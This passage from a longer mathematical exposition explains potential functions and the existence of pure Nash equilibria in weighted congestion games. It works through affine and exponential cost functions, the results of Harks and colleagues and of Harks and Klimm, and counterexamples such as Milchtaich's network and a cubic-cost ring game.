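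Players can even choose their own weights. Suppose several firms sell the same product, each firm chooses how many units to sell, and the price is p − ax when they sell x units in total. A firm's weight is the number of units it sells. A firm with weight w earns w(p − ax), so its cost is w(ax − p), which is the weight-scaled cost for the affine function ax − p. Such a game has infinitely many outcomes, so a potential alone does not guarantee an equilibrium. Harks and colleagues therefore assume that each player's possible weights form a closed and bounded set. Since P is continuous, it then reaches its minimum at some outcome, and that outcome is a pure equilibrium.

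### Exponential costs

Multiplying by the weights fails when the cost function is c(x) = 2^x. Players of weights 1 and 2 pay 1 × 2 + 2 × 8 = 18 in total if the lighter one joins first, and 2 × 4 + 1 × 8 = 16 if the heavier one does. But a weighted potential allows any positive multiplier for each player. With a multiplier of ½ for weight 1 and ¾ for weight 2, the totals are

½ × 2 + ¾ × 8 = 7 and ¾ × 4 + ½ × 8 = 7.

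The same two-step proof applies. If player i adds r_i times the resource's cost to the total on joining, and the total does not depend on the order in which players join, then P changes by r_i times the change in C_i whenever player i moves. P is therefore a weighted potential for the unscaled costs, with λ_i = 1/r_i.

The right multipliers follow from how an exponential grows. Let every resource have a cost of the form

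c_e(x) = a_e · exp(φx) + b_e,

where a_e and b_e can differ between resources but φ cannot. The function 2^x is the case with φ = ln 2, a = 1 and b = 0. Start with φ > 0, and suppose player i joins a resource whose load was y. The term a_e · exp(φ · load) grows by

a_e · exp(φ(y + w_i)) − a_e · exp(φy) = (1 − exp(−φw_i)) · a_e · exp(φ(y + w_i)).

The growth is a fixed fraction of the exponential part of what player i now pays. The fraction depends on the player's weight but not on the load or the resource, so it can serve as the multiplier:

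r_i = 1 − exp(−φw_i).

For φ = ln 2, this is 1 − 2^(−w_i), which gives the ½ and ¾ used above. The constant b_e is also part of the player's cost, so it needs the same multiplier. The full potential is

P(s) = Σ a_e · exp(φx_e) + Σ r_i · b_e.

The left sum runs over all resources, including unused ones, which contribute a_e each. The right sum runs over every player i and every resource e that player i uses. When player i joins a resource, P grows by r_i times the full cost there, and when player i leaves one, P falls by r_i times the full cost there before the move. Every change of strategy combines such steps, so P changes by r_i times the change in C_i.

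Panagopoulou and Spirakis found a potential function for the cost c(x) = exp(x) as a by-product of their work on algorithms. Their potential is the sum of the costs of all the resources. Harks and colleagues observe that this sum still works for costs of the form a_e · exp(φx), but not when a constant b_e is added to the cost. For example, let a single player of weight 1 choose between resources costing 2^x and 2^x + 5. The sum of the resources' costs is 8 whichever resource the player chooses, although the player's own cost is 2 on the first and 7 on the second. Harks and colleagues correct this by adding the terms r_i · b_e to the potential.

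Here is the potential for players of weights 1 and 2, where resource f costs 2^x and resource g costs 2^x + 1.

| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost | P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| f | f | 8 | 8 | 8 + 1 = 9 |
| f | g | 2 | 5 | 2 + 4 + ¾ = 6.75 |
| g | f | 3 | 4 | 4 + 2 + ½ = 6.5 |
| g | g | 9 | 9 | 1 + 8 + ½ + ¾ = 10.25 |

If both players start on f and player 1 moves to g, its cost falls by 5 and P falls by half as much, from 9 to 6.5. If player 2 moves instead, its cost falls by 3 and P falls by three quarters as much, from 9 to 6.75. Both moves lead to an equilibrium, and this time any further move by either player would raise that player's cost. Players who reach (f, g) therefore stay there, even though (g, f) has a lower potential.

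If φ is negative, 1 − exp(−φw_i) is negative for every player, so P rises when a player's cost falls. Reversing the sign of P fixes this and makes the multipliers exp(−φw_i) − 1. This case includes costs that rise with the load but level off, such as 1 − 2^(−x). For this cost, the multipliers are 1 for weight 1 and 3 for weight 2. If the two players join one at a time, the sum of each player's multiplier times their cost on joining is 1 × ½ + 3 × ⅞ = 3.125 when the weight-1 player joins first and 3 × ¾ + 1 × ⅞ = 3.125 when the weight-2 player joins first.

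### Why the exponents must match

A player must have the same multiplier on every resource it might use, but resources costing 2^x and 4^x require different multipliers. For players of weights 1 and 2, the multipliers ½ and ¾ suit 2^x. On a resource costing 4^x, the players' costs on joining, multiplied by ½ and ¾, add up to ½ × 4 + ¾ × 64 = 50 if the lighter player joins first and ¾ × 16 + ½ × 64 = 44 if the heavier one does. That resource needs multipliers of ¾ and 15/16, which give 63 in both orders.

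Doubling or halving both multipliers would not help, because what matters is their ratio. To see this, let the two players share one resource with cost function c, and give each a private resource as an alternative. Player 1 moves to the shared resource, player 2 joins it, player 1 leaves and player 2 leaves. The costs of the private resources cancel over these four moves. A weighted potential must end at its starting value, so

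r_1 · (c(1) − c(3)) + r_2 · (c(3) − c(2)) = 0,

and therefore r_2/r_1 = (c(3) − c(1)) / (c(3) − c(2)).

For c(x) = 2^x, the ratio is 6/4 = 1.5. For c(x) = 4^x, it is 60/48 = 1.25. In general, for a · exp(φx) + b, it is 1 + exp(−φ), which differs for every φ. If the players can choose between their private resources and two shared resources with different values of φ, no pair of multipliers satisfies both equations, so the game has no weighted potential.

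Affine and exponential costs cannot be combined either. A non-constant affine function requires a ratio of 2, the ratio of the weights themselves, while an exponential function requires 1 + exp(−φ), which equals 2 only if φ = 0. The affine case is the limit of the exponential one as φ approaches zero, because 1 − exp(−φw_i) is then close to φw_i and the multipliers are almost proportional to the weights.

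The same problem arises with exponential costs when a player's weight varies between resources. A job that has weight 1 on one machine and 2 on another would need two different multipliers, even if every machine had the same φ. With affine costs, the weight on each machine is the correct multiplier, so weight-scaled costs need no further adjustment.

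## Which cost functions guarantee a potential

Every weighted congestion game with affine costs has an exact potential for the weight-scaled costs, and every one with exponential costs that share a common exponent has a weighted potential. Harks and colleagues proved that no other continuous cost functions guarantee either kind of potential. Their proof applies the four-cycle test to a generic game, with arbitrary weights and strategies, and derives the conditions the cost functions must satisfy to pass.

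### The test on a generic game

Suppose player i, with weight x, and player j, with weight y, take turns switching between two strategies each, with i moving first. The game has an exact potential if the four changes in the moving player's cost always sum to zero.

Harks and colleagues sort the resources into 16 classes, according to whether each of the two players uses a resource in its first strategy, its second, both or neither. Twelve of these classes contribute zero to the sum. If one player uses a resource in both strategies or in neither, that player's switches do not change its own cost there, and the other player's two switches change the other player's cost there by opposite amounts. The remaining four classes contain the resources that each player uses in exactly one of its two strategies.

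Take such a resource, with cost function c, and let z be the load that the other players put on it. If i and j both start elsewhere, i joins and pays x·c(x + z), and j joins and pays y·c(x + y + z). Then i leaves and saves x·c(x + y + z), and j leaves and saves y·c(y + z). These four amounts cancel exactly when

x·c(x + z) + y·c(x + y + z) = y·c(y + z) + x·c(x + y + z).

The equation restates the previous section's condition on the order of joining. The left side is the total of the two players' costs on joining if i joins first, and the right side is the total if j does. For c(t) = t², where t is the load, the right side minus the left is xy(x − y) for every z, so squared costs violate the condition for any two players of different weights.

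If every cost function in a set satisfies the equation for all positive x and y and all z ≥ 0, then every four-cycle in every game sums to zero, and every game has an exact potential. Conversely, if a function c fails the equation for some x, y and z, then some game with cost function c has no exact potential. Let three resources f, g and h have cost function c. Player i chooses f or g, player j chooses f or h, and a third player of weight z always uses f. (If z = 0, the third player is not needed.) The costs of g and h cancel over the four moves, leaving the difference between the two sides of the equation, up to sign. This is not zero, so the game has no exact potential.

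### Why only straight lines pass

When x and y differ, the equation means that the points on the graph of c at loads x + z, y + z and x + y + z lie on a straight line. This strongly suggests that the whole graph is a straight line. To prove it, Harks and colleagues let one of the weights shrink to zero. They assume only that c is locally bounded, meaning that it stays within finite limits on any closed interval of positive loads.

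Rearranging the equation gives

x·(c(x + y + z) − c(x + z)) = y·(c(x + y + z) − c(y + z)).

Fix x and a positive z, and let y approach zero. The bracket on the right stays bounded, so the right side approaches zero, and c cannot jump. Dividing both sides by y before taking the limit gives

x·c′(x + z) = c(x + z) − c(z).

With t = x + z, this becomes the differential equation

c′(t) = (c(t) − c(z)) / (t − z).

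The right side, which we call s(t), is the slope of the line between the points at z and t on the graph of c. By the quotient rule, s′(t) = (c′(t) − s(t)) / (t − z), which is zero because c′(t) = s(t). The slope s is therefore constant, and c(t) = c(z) + s·(t − z) for every t above z. Since z can be as small as we like, c is affine at all positive loads.

This result holds for weight-scaled costs. With unscaled costs, the four changes cancel only if c(x + z) = c(y + z), so only constant functions guarantee an exact potential.

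### One factor for each player

A weighted potential gives each player i a factor λ_i, and dividing each player's cost by its factor produces a game with an exact potential. Whether such factors exist does not depend on the cost convention, so unscaled costs will do, and they keep the algebra short. The four-cycle test on the divided costs requires

λ_i / λ_j = (c(x + y + z) − c(x + z)) / (c(x + y + z) − c(y + z)).

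The numerator is how much j's arrival adds to i's cost, and the denominator is how much i's arrival adds to j's cost. If both amounts are zero, any factors work. With weight-scaled costs, the ratio has an extra factor of x/y.

As in the previous section, this ratio must be the same on every resource the two players might share. With more players, it must also be the same at every load z the others might put on it. Here are the ratio's values for players of weights 1 and 2.

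| Cost function | z = 0 | z = 1 | z = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| t | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2^t | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| t² | 1.60 | 1.71 | 1.78 |
| t⁴ | 1.23 | 1.37 | 1.47 |
| 1/(6 − t) | 1.60 | 1.50 | 1.33 |

The last two rows show the fourth-power cost function that road planners use and the delay function that telecommunications engineers use for a link of capacity 6. Neither function gives a constant ratio.

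A changing ratio can be used to build a game with no weighted potential. Suppose players of weights 1 and 2 can each use a private resource or either of two shared ones, and every resource costs t². A third player of weight 1 always uses the second shared resource. A weighted potential would need λ_1/λ_2 = 1.6 for a four-cycle through the first shared resource and 12/7, or about 1.71, for one through the second, so no weighted potential exists. The general construction by Harks and colleagues places a player on each shared resource, for a total of four players and four resources.

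The ratio for t² approaches 2, the value for affine costs, as the background load grows, because both players are then small relative to the load and a smooth curve is nearly straight over a short distance. If players are so small that no individual affects the load, the restriction on cost functions can disappear. *Non-Potential Congestion Games with a Continuum of Players* (2026) points out that such a game always has a weighted potential if each player contributes to only one aggregate load. Rescaling each player's costs by its contribution is enough to obtain one.

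### The recurrence

The last step is to find every function whose ratio does not change with z. Harks and colleagues do this using evenly spaced loads. Letting a weight shrink to zero does not work this time, because λ_i/λ_j could then grow without limit.

Choose a small weight δ. Let the two players have weights δ and 2δ, and let a third have weight mδ, where m can be any whole number from zero up. Write f_n for c(nδ) and ρ for the ratio λ_1/λ_2. The condition is then

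f_(m+3) − f_(m+1) = ρ·(f_(m+3) − f_(m+2)) for every m.

If ρ = 1, then f_(m+1) = f_(m+2) for every m, so the cost is constant. Otherwise let q = 1/(ρ − 1) and rearrange:

f_(m+3) − (1 + q)·f_(m+2) + q·f_(m+1) = 0.

This is a second-order linear recurrence, in which any two consecutive values determine the next. To solve it, substitute f_n = u^n and divide by the common power of u. The result is the characteristic equation

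u² − (1 + q)u + q = (u − 1)(u − q) = 0,

whose roots are 1 and q. There are two cases:

- If q ≠ 1, the solutions are f_n = b + a·q^n.
- If q = 1, the root is repeated and the solutions are f_n = b + a·n.

The constants a and b can match any first two values, so the recurrence has no other solutions. Rewriting the recurrence as f_(m+3) − f_(m+2) = q·(f_(m+2) − f_(m+1)) shows that each increase in cost is q times the previous one. For 2^t with δ = 1, the ratio ρ is 1.5, so q is 2, and the cost rises by 2, then 4, then 8. For an affine function, ρ is 2 and q is 1, so the cost rises by the same amount each time.

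A negative q would make the cost alternate up and down, but continuity rules this out. The same argument applies with a step of δ/2, and two half steps multiply the increase by the square of the q for that step. The original q is that square, so it is positive. Hence q^n can be written as exp(φnδ) with φ = (ln q)/δ, and at every load t = nδ,

c(t) = a·exp(φt) + b.

Taking smaller steps adds loads in between without changing the formula at the old ones, and continuity extends it to every positive load.

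If a set of cost functions guarantees a weighted potential, all its non-constant functions must have the same ρ and therefore the same q. Affine functions have q = 1 and exponential functions have q = exp(φδ), so the set contains either only affine functions or only functions a·exp(φt) + b with one common φ. Constant functions can be in either kind of set because they impose no condition on ρ.

### Particular games can still have a potential

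These theorems concern every game that can be built from a set of cost functions, so a particular game may have a potential even if its costs are neither affine nor exponential. In Rosenthal's case, for instance, all the weights are equal, so x = y and the functional equation holds for any c.

Harks and colleagues give an example with three players of weights 1, 2 and 5. The cost function is 0 up to load 1, rises linearly to 10 at load 3, falls to 8 at load 5, rises back to 10 at load 6 and stays there. An exact potential requires each pair of players to pass the straight-line test both with and without the third player on the resource.

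| Pair of weights | Third player present | Loads to compare | Costs at those loads | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | No | 1, 2, 3 | 0, 5, 10 | 5 |
| 1 and 5 | No | 1, 5, 6 | 0, 8, 10 | 2 |
| 2 and 5 | No | 2, 5, 7 | 5, 8, 10 | 1 |
| 1 and 2 | Yes | 6, 7, 8 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| 1 and 5 | Yes | 3, 7, 8 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |
| 2 and 5 | Yes | 3, 6, 8 | 10, 10, 10 | 0 |

All six sets of points lie on straight lines, although the lines differ. Every game with these three players and this cost function therefore has an exact potential, whatever the strategy sets. (The caption to the graph of the function gives the weights as 1, 3 and 5, which is a misprint. Weights 1 and 3 would require the costs at loads 1, 3 and 4 to lie on a line, and they are 0, 10 and 9.)

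In the example, a player who shares a resource has a weight-scaled cost of 10 times its weight. A player alone on a resource has a cost 10 lower than that, which gives 0, 10 and 40 for weights 1, 2 and 5. The sum of 10·(load) − 10 over all resources in use is therefore an exact potential. A player of weight w adds 10w − 10 to this sum by joining an empty resource and 10w by joining an occupied one, which is the player's cost in each case. The same reduction for being alone works for any three different weights, as long as no weight is the sum of the other two. Otherwise one player and a pair could produce the same load, and the cost per unit of weight would have to be the same for both.

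The guarantee depends on the exact set of players. If a second player of weight 1 joins, it can share a resource with the original players of weights 1 and 2. The test then compares the costs at loads 2, 3 and 4, which are 5, 10 and 9, so it fails.

Restricting the strategy sets does not help in the same way. Harks and colleagues show that their results still hold if every strategy is a single resource and all players have the same set of strategies. Games with two players and three resources are enough for the result on exact potentials, and games with four players and four resources are enough for the result on weighted potentials.

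For exact potentials, two-player games are enough to force the cost function to be affine, and showing this takes no calculus. If the players have weights 1 and 2, the costs at loads 1, 2 and 3 must lie on a line. Weights 1 and 3 then put the cost at load 4 on the same line, weights 1 and 4 do the same for load 5, and so on. Repeating the argument with smaller units of weight covers the loads in between. If all weights must be whole numbers, the cost function only has to be affine at whole-number loads, because no others occur.

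A game without a weighted potential may still have a generalised ordinal potential, and so a pure equilibrium. A generalised ordinal potential always exists when each strategy is a single resource and costs never fall as the load rises. Harks and Klimm later showed that, for unrestricted strategy sets, a pure equilibrium is guaranteed for the same two families of cost functions and no others.

### The two-player exception

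With only two players in the game, there is no background load, so the ratio λ_1/λ_2 has to be constant only across resources. This allows many more cost functions. Let m be any strictly monotonic function, meaning one that always rises or always falls, and let every resource have a cost of the form

c_e(t) = a_e·m(t) + b_e.

The constants b_e cancel in each difference, and the a_e cancel in the ratio, leaving

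λ_1 / λ_2 = (m(x + y) − m(x)) / (m(x + y) − m(y)).

Both differences have the same sign, so the ratio is positive, and it is the same on every resource. Harks and colleagues conclude that every two-player game with such costs has a weighted potential.

The potential is the sum of the players' costs as they join one at a time, with player 1's costs multiplied by |m(x + y) − m(y)| and player 2's by |m(x + y) − m(x)|. For m(t) = t⁴ and weights 1 and 2, the multipliers are 81 − 16 = 65 and 81 − 1 = 80. On a resource with cost t⁴, the total is the same in either order, with 65 × 1 + 80 × 81 = 6545 if the lighter player joins first and 80 × 16 + 65 × 81 = 6545 if the heavier one does.

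Two hauliers could therefore choose among any roads with costs a_e·t⁴ + b_e and be sure of reaching a pure Nash equilibrium. Links with delay 1/(u − t) qualify if and only if they all have the same capacity u, because changing u does more than scale the delay or add a constant to it. The result also covers two users who split fixed costs in proportion to their weights, so that each pays b_e/t per unit of weight. Anshelevich and co-authors had already found a potential for that case.

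A third player who never moves can break the guarantee. If it adds δ to the load on one resource, the other two players in effect face the cost function c(t + δ) there instead of c(t). For the exception still to apply, c(t + δ) must be an affine transform of c(t), so that

c(t + δ) = a·c(t) + b

for some constants a and b that may depend on δ. Harks and Klimm derive a recurrence directly from this condition, and it again leaves only affine and exponential functions. The fourth power fails because (t + 1)⁴ contains powers of t that no multiple of t⁴ can supply.

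Harks and colleagues state the exception more broadly, for games with any number of players in which at most two can use each resource. That version is not correct in general, because the ratios for different pairs must also fit together. Suppose players of weights 1, 2 and 3 each have a private resource, and each pair can also share a resource that costs t². The three pairs require

λ_1/λ_2 = 8/5, λ_2/λ_3 = 21/16 and λ_1/λ_3 = 15/7.

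The first two give λ_1/λ_3 = 2.1, but 15/7 is about 2.14, so the game has no weighted potential. The result still holds for two-player games.

### Weights that vary by resource or by choice

As the previous section showed, affine costs still give an exact potential in two extensions of the model, one where weights differ between resources and one where players choose their own weights. Harks and colleagues prove that in both extensions, affine functions are the only continuous cost functions that guarantee even a weighted potential. Exponential functions were the only other candidates, because each extension includes ordinary weighted games as a special case.

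Affine costs guarantee a potential because any two players sharing a resource affect each other's weight-scaled costs equally. If players of weights x and y share a resource with cost function c(t) = at + b, each one's arrival adds a·x·y to the other's weight-scaled cost. The ratio λ_i/λ_j is therefore 1 for all weights.

Exponential costs have no such symmetry. Suppose every machine costs 2^t, player 2 has weight 1 everywhere, and player 1 has weight 1 on machine A but weight 2 on machine B. On A, the players affect each other equally, so λ_1/λ_2 must be 1. On B, player 2's arrival adds 2 × (8 − 4) = 8 to player 1's weight-scaled cost, while player 1's arrival adds 8 − 2 = 6 to player 2's, so λ_1/λ_2 must be 4/3. If each player also has a private machine, both conditions must hold at once, which is impossible, so the game has no weighted potential. The same conflict arises on a single shared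 machine if player 1 can choose between weight 1 and weight 2 there.

In both extensions, a player no longer has a single fixed weight, so the choice between scaled and unscaled costs affects equilibria as well as the form of the potential. *Congestion Games with Variable Demands* (Harks and Klimm, 2015) shows that when weights vary by resource, only affine cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium with weight-scaled costs, and only constant functions do with unscaled costs. Without scaling, a player of weight x adds a·x to the other player's cost and a player of weight y adds a·y, so the ratio λ_i/λ_j is y/x, which varies by resource.

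Harks and Klimm also considered other multipliers for the costs. They found that for a non-constant exponential function with exponent φ > 0, the multiplier would have to be proportional to 1 − exp(−φw), where w is the player's weight on that resource. This multiplier produced the exponential potential in the previous section. It differs from the multiplier w, which makes a player's cost on a resource proportional to its weight there.

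When players choose their weights, Harks and Klimm define each player's payoff as a utility from its weight minus its costs. The utility never falls as the weight grows, but it may rise more and more slowly. With weight-scaled costs, increasing affine functions still guarantee a pure equilibrium. So do exponential functions a·exp(φt) with no added constant, where a and φ are positive and φ is the same for every resource. In some games with these exponential costs, however, players can keep making improving moves forever, each gaining more than some fixed amount, so they may never reach an equilibrium. With unscaled costs, these exponential functions still guarantee an equilibrium, but affine functions no longer do.

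## Which cost functions guarantee a pure equilibrium

A game without a potential can still have a pure equilibrium, as the game between the smuggler and the officer does when they can stay at home. The theorem on potentials therefore does not settle which cost functions guarantee an equilibrium. Harks and Klimm proved that in weighted games with three or more players, the only continuous cost functions that guarantee a pure equilibrium are the affine ones and the exponential ones with a common exponent. With quadratic or cubic costs, for example, such a game may have no pure equilibrium. With only two players, many more cost functions qualify.

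### Early counterexamples

Libman and Orda (2001), in *Atomic resource sharing in noncooperative networks*, studied users who each send all their traffic along one path. They built a network in which two such users, with weights 1 and 2 and the same origin and destination, have no pure equilibrium, and so did Fotakis and colleagues. In both games, each edge has a specified cost at loads 1, 2 and 3, the only loads that can occur, and the cost never falls as the load rises. Goemans and colleagues built a two-player game of this kind using polynomial costs of degree at most two, so the problem is not limited to irregular cost functions.

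*Network Topology and Equilibrium Existence in Weighted Network Congestion Games* (Milchtaich, 2015) gives a version that is easy to check. A light player of weight 1 and a heavy player of weight 2 both travel from O to D through a network with two intermediate junctions, U and V.

| Road | Cost at load x |
|---|---|
| O to U | (9/8)x² |
| O to V | 27 |
| U to V | 15x |
| U to D | 32 |
| V to D | 5x |
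| O to D | 31x |

There are four routes from O to D: the direct road, the route through U, the route through V, and a zigzag through U and then V. Whatever the heavy player does, the light player's best route is either the zigzag or the direct road. The heavy player's best reply to either of these is the route through U or the route through V. So only four outcomes could be equilibria.

| Light player | Heavy player | Light player's cost | Heavy player's cost | Improving move |
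|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zigzag | Through U | 30.125 | 42.125 | Heavy player to V, for 42 |
| Zigzag | Through V | 31.125 | 42 | Light player to the direct road, for 31 |
| Direct | Through V | 31 | 37 | Heavy player to U, for 36.5 |
| Direct | Through U | 31 | 36.5 | Light player to the zigzag, for 30.125 |

Each move leads to the next row, and the last leads back to the first. Two of the four moves reduce the moving player's cost by only 1/8, so small changes in the cost functions can restore an equilibrium. If the coefficient of x² is 10/9 instead of 9/8, the heavy player in the first row has a cost of 42 on either route, and that outcome becomes an equilibrium.

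### A game with cubic costs

Milchtaich's game mixes constant, linear and quadratic costs. Giving every resource the same cost function does not guarantee a pure equilibrium either. Harks and Klimm give a counterexample with six resources, f1 to f6, each with cost x³ at load x.

There are three players, with weights 1, 2 and 1. Player 3 has only one strategy, {f3, f4}, so it never moves, but it adds 1 to the load on both of those resources. The other two players each have two strategies:

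- Player 1 chooses a = {f1, f2, f3} or b = {f4, f5, f6}.
- Player 2 chooses a = {f1, f2, f4} or b = {f3, f5, f6}.

We can picture the game as a rectangular ring road. The north side consists of f1 and f2, the south side of f5 and f6, the east side of f3 and the west side of f4. Player 1 travels from the north-west corner to the south-east, and player 2 from the north-east to the south-west. Each can go either way round, using one long side and one short side, and their routes always share exactly one side.

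| Player 1 | Player 2 | Load on f1 and f2 | Load on f3 | Load on f4 | Load on f5 and f6 | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | a | 3 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 27 + 27 + 8 = 62 | 27 + 27 + 27 = 81 |
| a | b | 1 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 + 64 = 66 | 64 + 8 + 8 = 80 |
| b | b | 0 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 8 + 27 + 27 = 62 | 27 + 27 + 27 = 81 |
| b | a | 2 | 1 | 4 | 1 | 64 + 1 + 1 = 66 | 8 + 8 + 64 = 80 |

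These are costs per unit of weight, and multiplying by weight doubles player 2's costs. Player 1's cost is 62 when they share a long side and 66 when they share a short side. Player 2's cost is 81 when they share a long side and 80 when they share a short side. One of them can therefore always lower its cost by going round the other way. Starting from the first row, player 2 (the smuggler) moves to b, player 1 (the customs officer) follows, player 2 moves back to a, and player 1 follows again.

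### Costs that change direction

The method behind the cubic game starts from a simpler game. Two players, of weights 1 and 2, choose between two resources with the same cost function, which is 1 at load 1, 3 at load 2 and 2 at load 3. The light player has cost 1 alone and 2 when sharing, so it prefers to be alone. The heavy player has cost 3 alone and 2 when sharing, so it prefers to share. One of them can therefore always lower its cost by switching resources, so there is no pure equilibrium.

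The cost function in this game rises and then falls. Harks and Klimm show that every continuous non-monotonic function c, meaning one that rises somewhere and falls somewhere else, leads to such a game. They look for a load h at which the cost differs from c(0) and starts to move back towards it, which always exists when c is not monotonic.

Suppose c(h) is above c(0), and c falls just after h. Give the heavy player weight h and the light player a very small weight ε for which c(h + ε) is below c(h). As ε shrinks, c(ε) approaches c(0) and c(h + ε) approaches c(h). For a small enough ε, therefore,

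c(ε) < c(h + ε) < c(h).

The light player has a lower cost alone, and the heavy player has a lower cost when the two share a resource. If c(h) is below c(0) and c rises just after h, all the inequalities reverse, so the light player prefers to share and the heavy player prefers to be alone. Neither case has a pure equilibrium.

Harks and Klimm proved in their Monotonicity Lemma that a set of continuous cost functions can guarantee a pure equilibrium only if every function in it is monotonic. Their counterexample for non-monotonic costs has two players and two resources with the same cost function. Every strategy is a single resource, and both players have the same strategies. The lemma therefore still holds when games are restricted in any of these ways.

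### Simulating other cost functions

The function x³ is monotonic, so the lemma alone does not rule it out. But players on the rectangle can behave as if they faced a different cost function that need not be monotonic.

Suppose a long side costs p(x) and a short side costs q(x) when players 1 and 2 put a load of x on it. If there are fixed players on a side, p or q already allows for their weight. Let W be the combined weight of players 1 and 2. A player of weight d then pays

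- p(W) + q(d) if the two share a long side
- p(d) + q(W) if they share a short side.

The first cost minus the second is g(W) − g(d), where g = p − q. This is also the difference in cost between sharing a resource with cost function g and using one alone, so players 1 and 2 have the same incentives on the rectangle as they would when choosing between two such resources. If g is not monotonic, there are weights for which no equilibrium exists, by the Monotonicity Lemma.

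The function g can be negative or switch between increasing and decreasing, even though every actual resource has a positive, increasing cost. The minus sign appears because a player who joins the other player on a long side leaves that player alone on a short side.

In the cubic game, each long side consists of two resources, so p(x) = 2x³. Each short side is one resource with the fixed player of weight 1 on it, so q(x) = (x + 1)³.

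| Load x | 2x³ | (x + 1)³ | g(x) = 2x³ − (x + 1)³ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 8 | −6 |
| 2 | 16 | 27 | −11 |
| 3 | 54 | 64 | −10 |

For player 1, g is −6 when it is alone and −10 when it shares, so sharing a long side lowers its cost by 4, from 66 to 62. For player 2, g is −11 when it is alone and −10 when it shares, so sharing a long side raises its cost by 1, from 80 to 81. The function g has its minimum at 1 + √2, or about 2.41, so weights on either side of the minimum, such as 1, 2 and their sum 3, can produce this pattern.

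The same construction works for any combination of the form

g(x) = a_1·c_1(x + δ_1) + a_2·c_2(x + δ_2) + …,

where the a's are positive or negative whole numbers and the shifts δ are zero or positive. Repeating a resource multiplies its cost by a whole number, and a fixed player of weight δ shifts its cost function by δ. The terms with positive coefficients go on the long sides, and those with negative coefficients go on the short sides. Harks and Klimm's Extended Monotonicity Lemma states that if a set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium, all these combinations must be monotonic.

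### The theorem for two players

With two players, there is nobody left to supply a shift, so the available combinations are a_1·c_1(x) + a_2·c_2(x). Requiring these to be monotonic leads to Harks and Klimm's first theorem. A set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every two-player weighted congestion game if and only if

- every function in the set is monotonic, and
- any two non-constant functions c_1 and c_2 in the set satisfy c_1(x) = a·c_2(x) + b for some constants a and b.

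The second condition means that all the non-constant functions have the same shape, up to vertical stretching, flipping and shifting. The functions x and x², for example, do not. If the long sides of the rectangle cost 2x² and the short sides cost 9x, with no fixed players, then weights of 1 and 2 again give a game without an equilibrium, because 2x² − 9x has the values −7, −10 and −9 at loads 1, 2 and 3.

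| | Player 1's cost | Player 2's cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing a long side | 18 + 9 = 27 | 18 + 18 = 36 |
| Sharing a short side | 2 + 27 = 29 | 8 + 27 = 35 |

This game has only four resources. Linear costs alone would guarantee an equilibrium, and so would quadratic costs of the form ax² + b with two players, but a mixture of linear and quadratic costs does not.

To prove that the second condition is necessary in general, suppose c_1 and c_2 both rise with the load. (If one of them falls, multiplying it by −1 changes nothing in the argument.) Compare how far each has risen from its starting value:

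R(x) = (c_2(x) − c_2(0)) / (c_1(x) − c_1(0)).

If R takes different values at two loads, some fraction n/m lies strictly between those values. The combination m·c_2 − n·c_1 is then above its starting value at one of the loads and below it at the other, so it is not monotonic. R must therefore be constant, which makes c_2 an affine transform of c_1. When c_1 = x and c_2 = x², for instance, R(x) = x. The fraction 9/2 lies between R(1) and R(5) and gives the combination 2x² − 9x used above. If c_1 is flat at first, the denominator of R is zero there, but exchanging the roles of c_1 and c_2 shows that c_2 must be flat over the same stretch.

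For the converse, suppose all the costs have the form a·c(x) + b for one monotonic function c. If the players' weights are equal, Rosenthal's potential applies. Otherwise, let w_1 be the smaller weight and w_2 the larger. A resource in use can only have load w_1, w_2 or w_1 + w_2, and there are three cases.

1. If c takes three different values at these loads, it behaves like a strictly monotonic function. The game then has the weighted potential from the previous section.
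2. If c(w_1) = c(w_2), the cost of a resource depends only on how many players use it. The game is equivalent to an unweighted one, so Rosenthal's potential applies again.
3. If c(w_2) = c(w_1 + w_2), the heavy player's cost is the same whether or not it has company. Compare outcomes by the heavy player's cost first, and by the light player's cost if the heavy player's is the same. An improving move by the heavy player lowers the first number. An improving move by the light player leaves the first number unchanged and lowers the second. Play can therefore never return to an earlier outcome.

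In all three cases, the game has the finite improvement property and therefore a pure equilibrium.

Weighted potentials do not cover the third case. Suppose the cost at load x is c(x) = min(x, 2), and two players have weights 1 and 2. The heavy player's arrival raises the light player's cost from 1 to 2, while the light player's arrival does not change the heavy player's cost. No positive factors can make these two effects equal, so the game has no weighted potential if each player also has a private alternative. It still has a pure equilibrium, and improving moves always lead to one.

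The two-player theorem also explains why the early counterexamples do not conflict with Anshelevich and co-authors' result for two players who split fixed costs. All cost functions in that model are multiples of 1/x, while the counterexamples use functions of different shapes.

### The theorem for three or more players

A third player can provide a shift. If it has weight δ and never moves, the other two can face both c(x) and c(x + δ). As the previous section showed, these have the same shape for every δ only if c is affine or exponential. The two-player condition still applies, because the third player might use a separate resource of its own. This prevents affine and non-constant exponential functions from appearing together, and it prevents exponential functions from having different exponents. Harks and Klimm's second theorem follows. A set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure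 equilibrium in every weighted congestion game if and only if one of these holds:

- every function in the set is affine
- every function in the set has the form a·exp(φx) + b, where a and b can vary but φ is the same throughout.

These conditions are sufficient because games with affine or exponential costs have potential functions. If a set of cost functions satisfies neither condition, some game with at most three players and costs from that set has no pure equilibrium.

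The proof also gives a way to find such a game for any other monotonic cost function. With c_1(x) = c(x) and c_2(x) = c(x + δ), the ratio R from the two-player proof becomes

R(x) = (c(x + δ) − c(δ)) / (c(x) − c(0)).

For affine functions, R is always 1, and for 2^x with δ = 1 it is always 2. For x³ with δ = 1, it is 7 at load 1 but about 1.94 at load 4. Since 2 lies between these values, 2x³ − (x + 1)³ cannot be monotonic. Any other fraction between them would also work but might require more resources.

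### Comparison with the theorem on potentials

For three or more players, the two theorems identify the same cost functions, but the existence theorem has a stronger negative result. It shows that every other set of continuous functions allows a game with no pure equilibrium, and therefore no potential of any kind.

Harks and Klimm also show that a set of continuous cost functions guarantees a pure equilibrium in every game if and only if it guarantees the finite improvement property in every game. This holds both for two-player games and for games in general. So if such a set guarantees an equilibrium, players who keep making improving moves will reach one.

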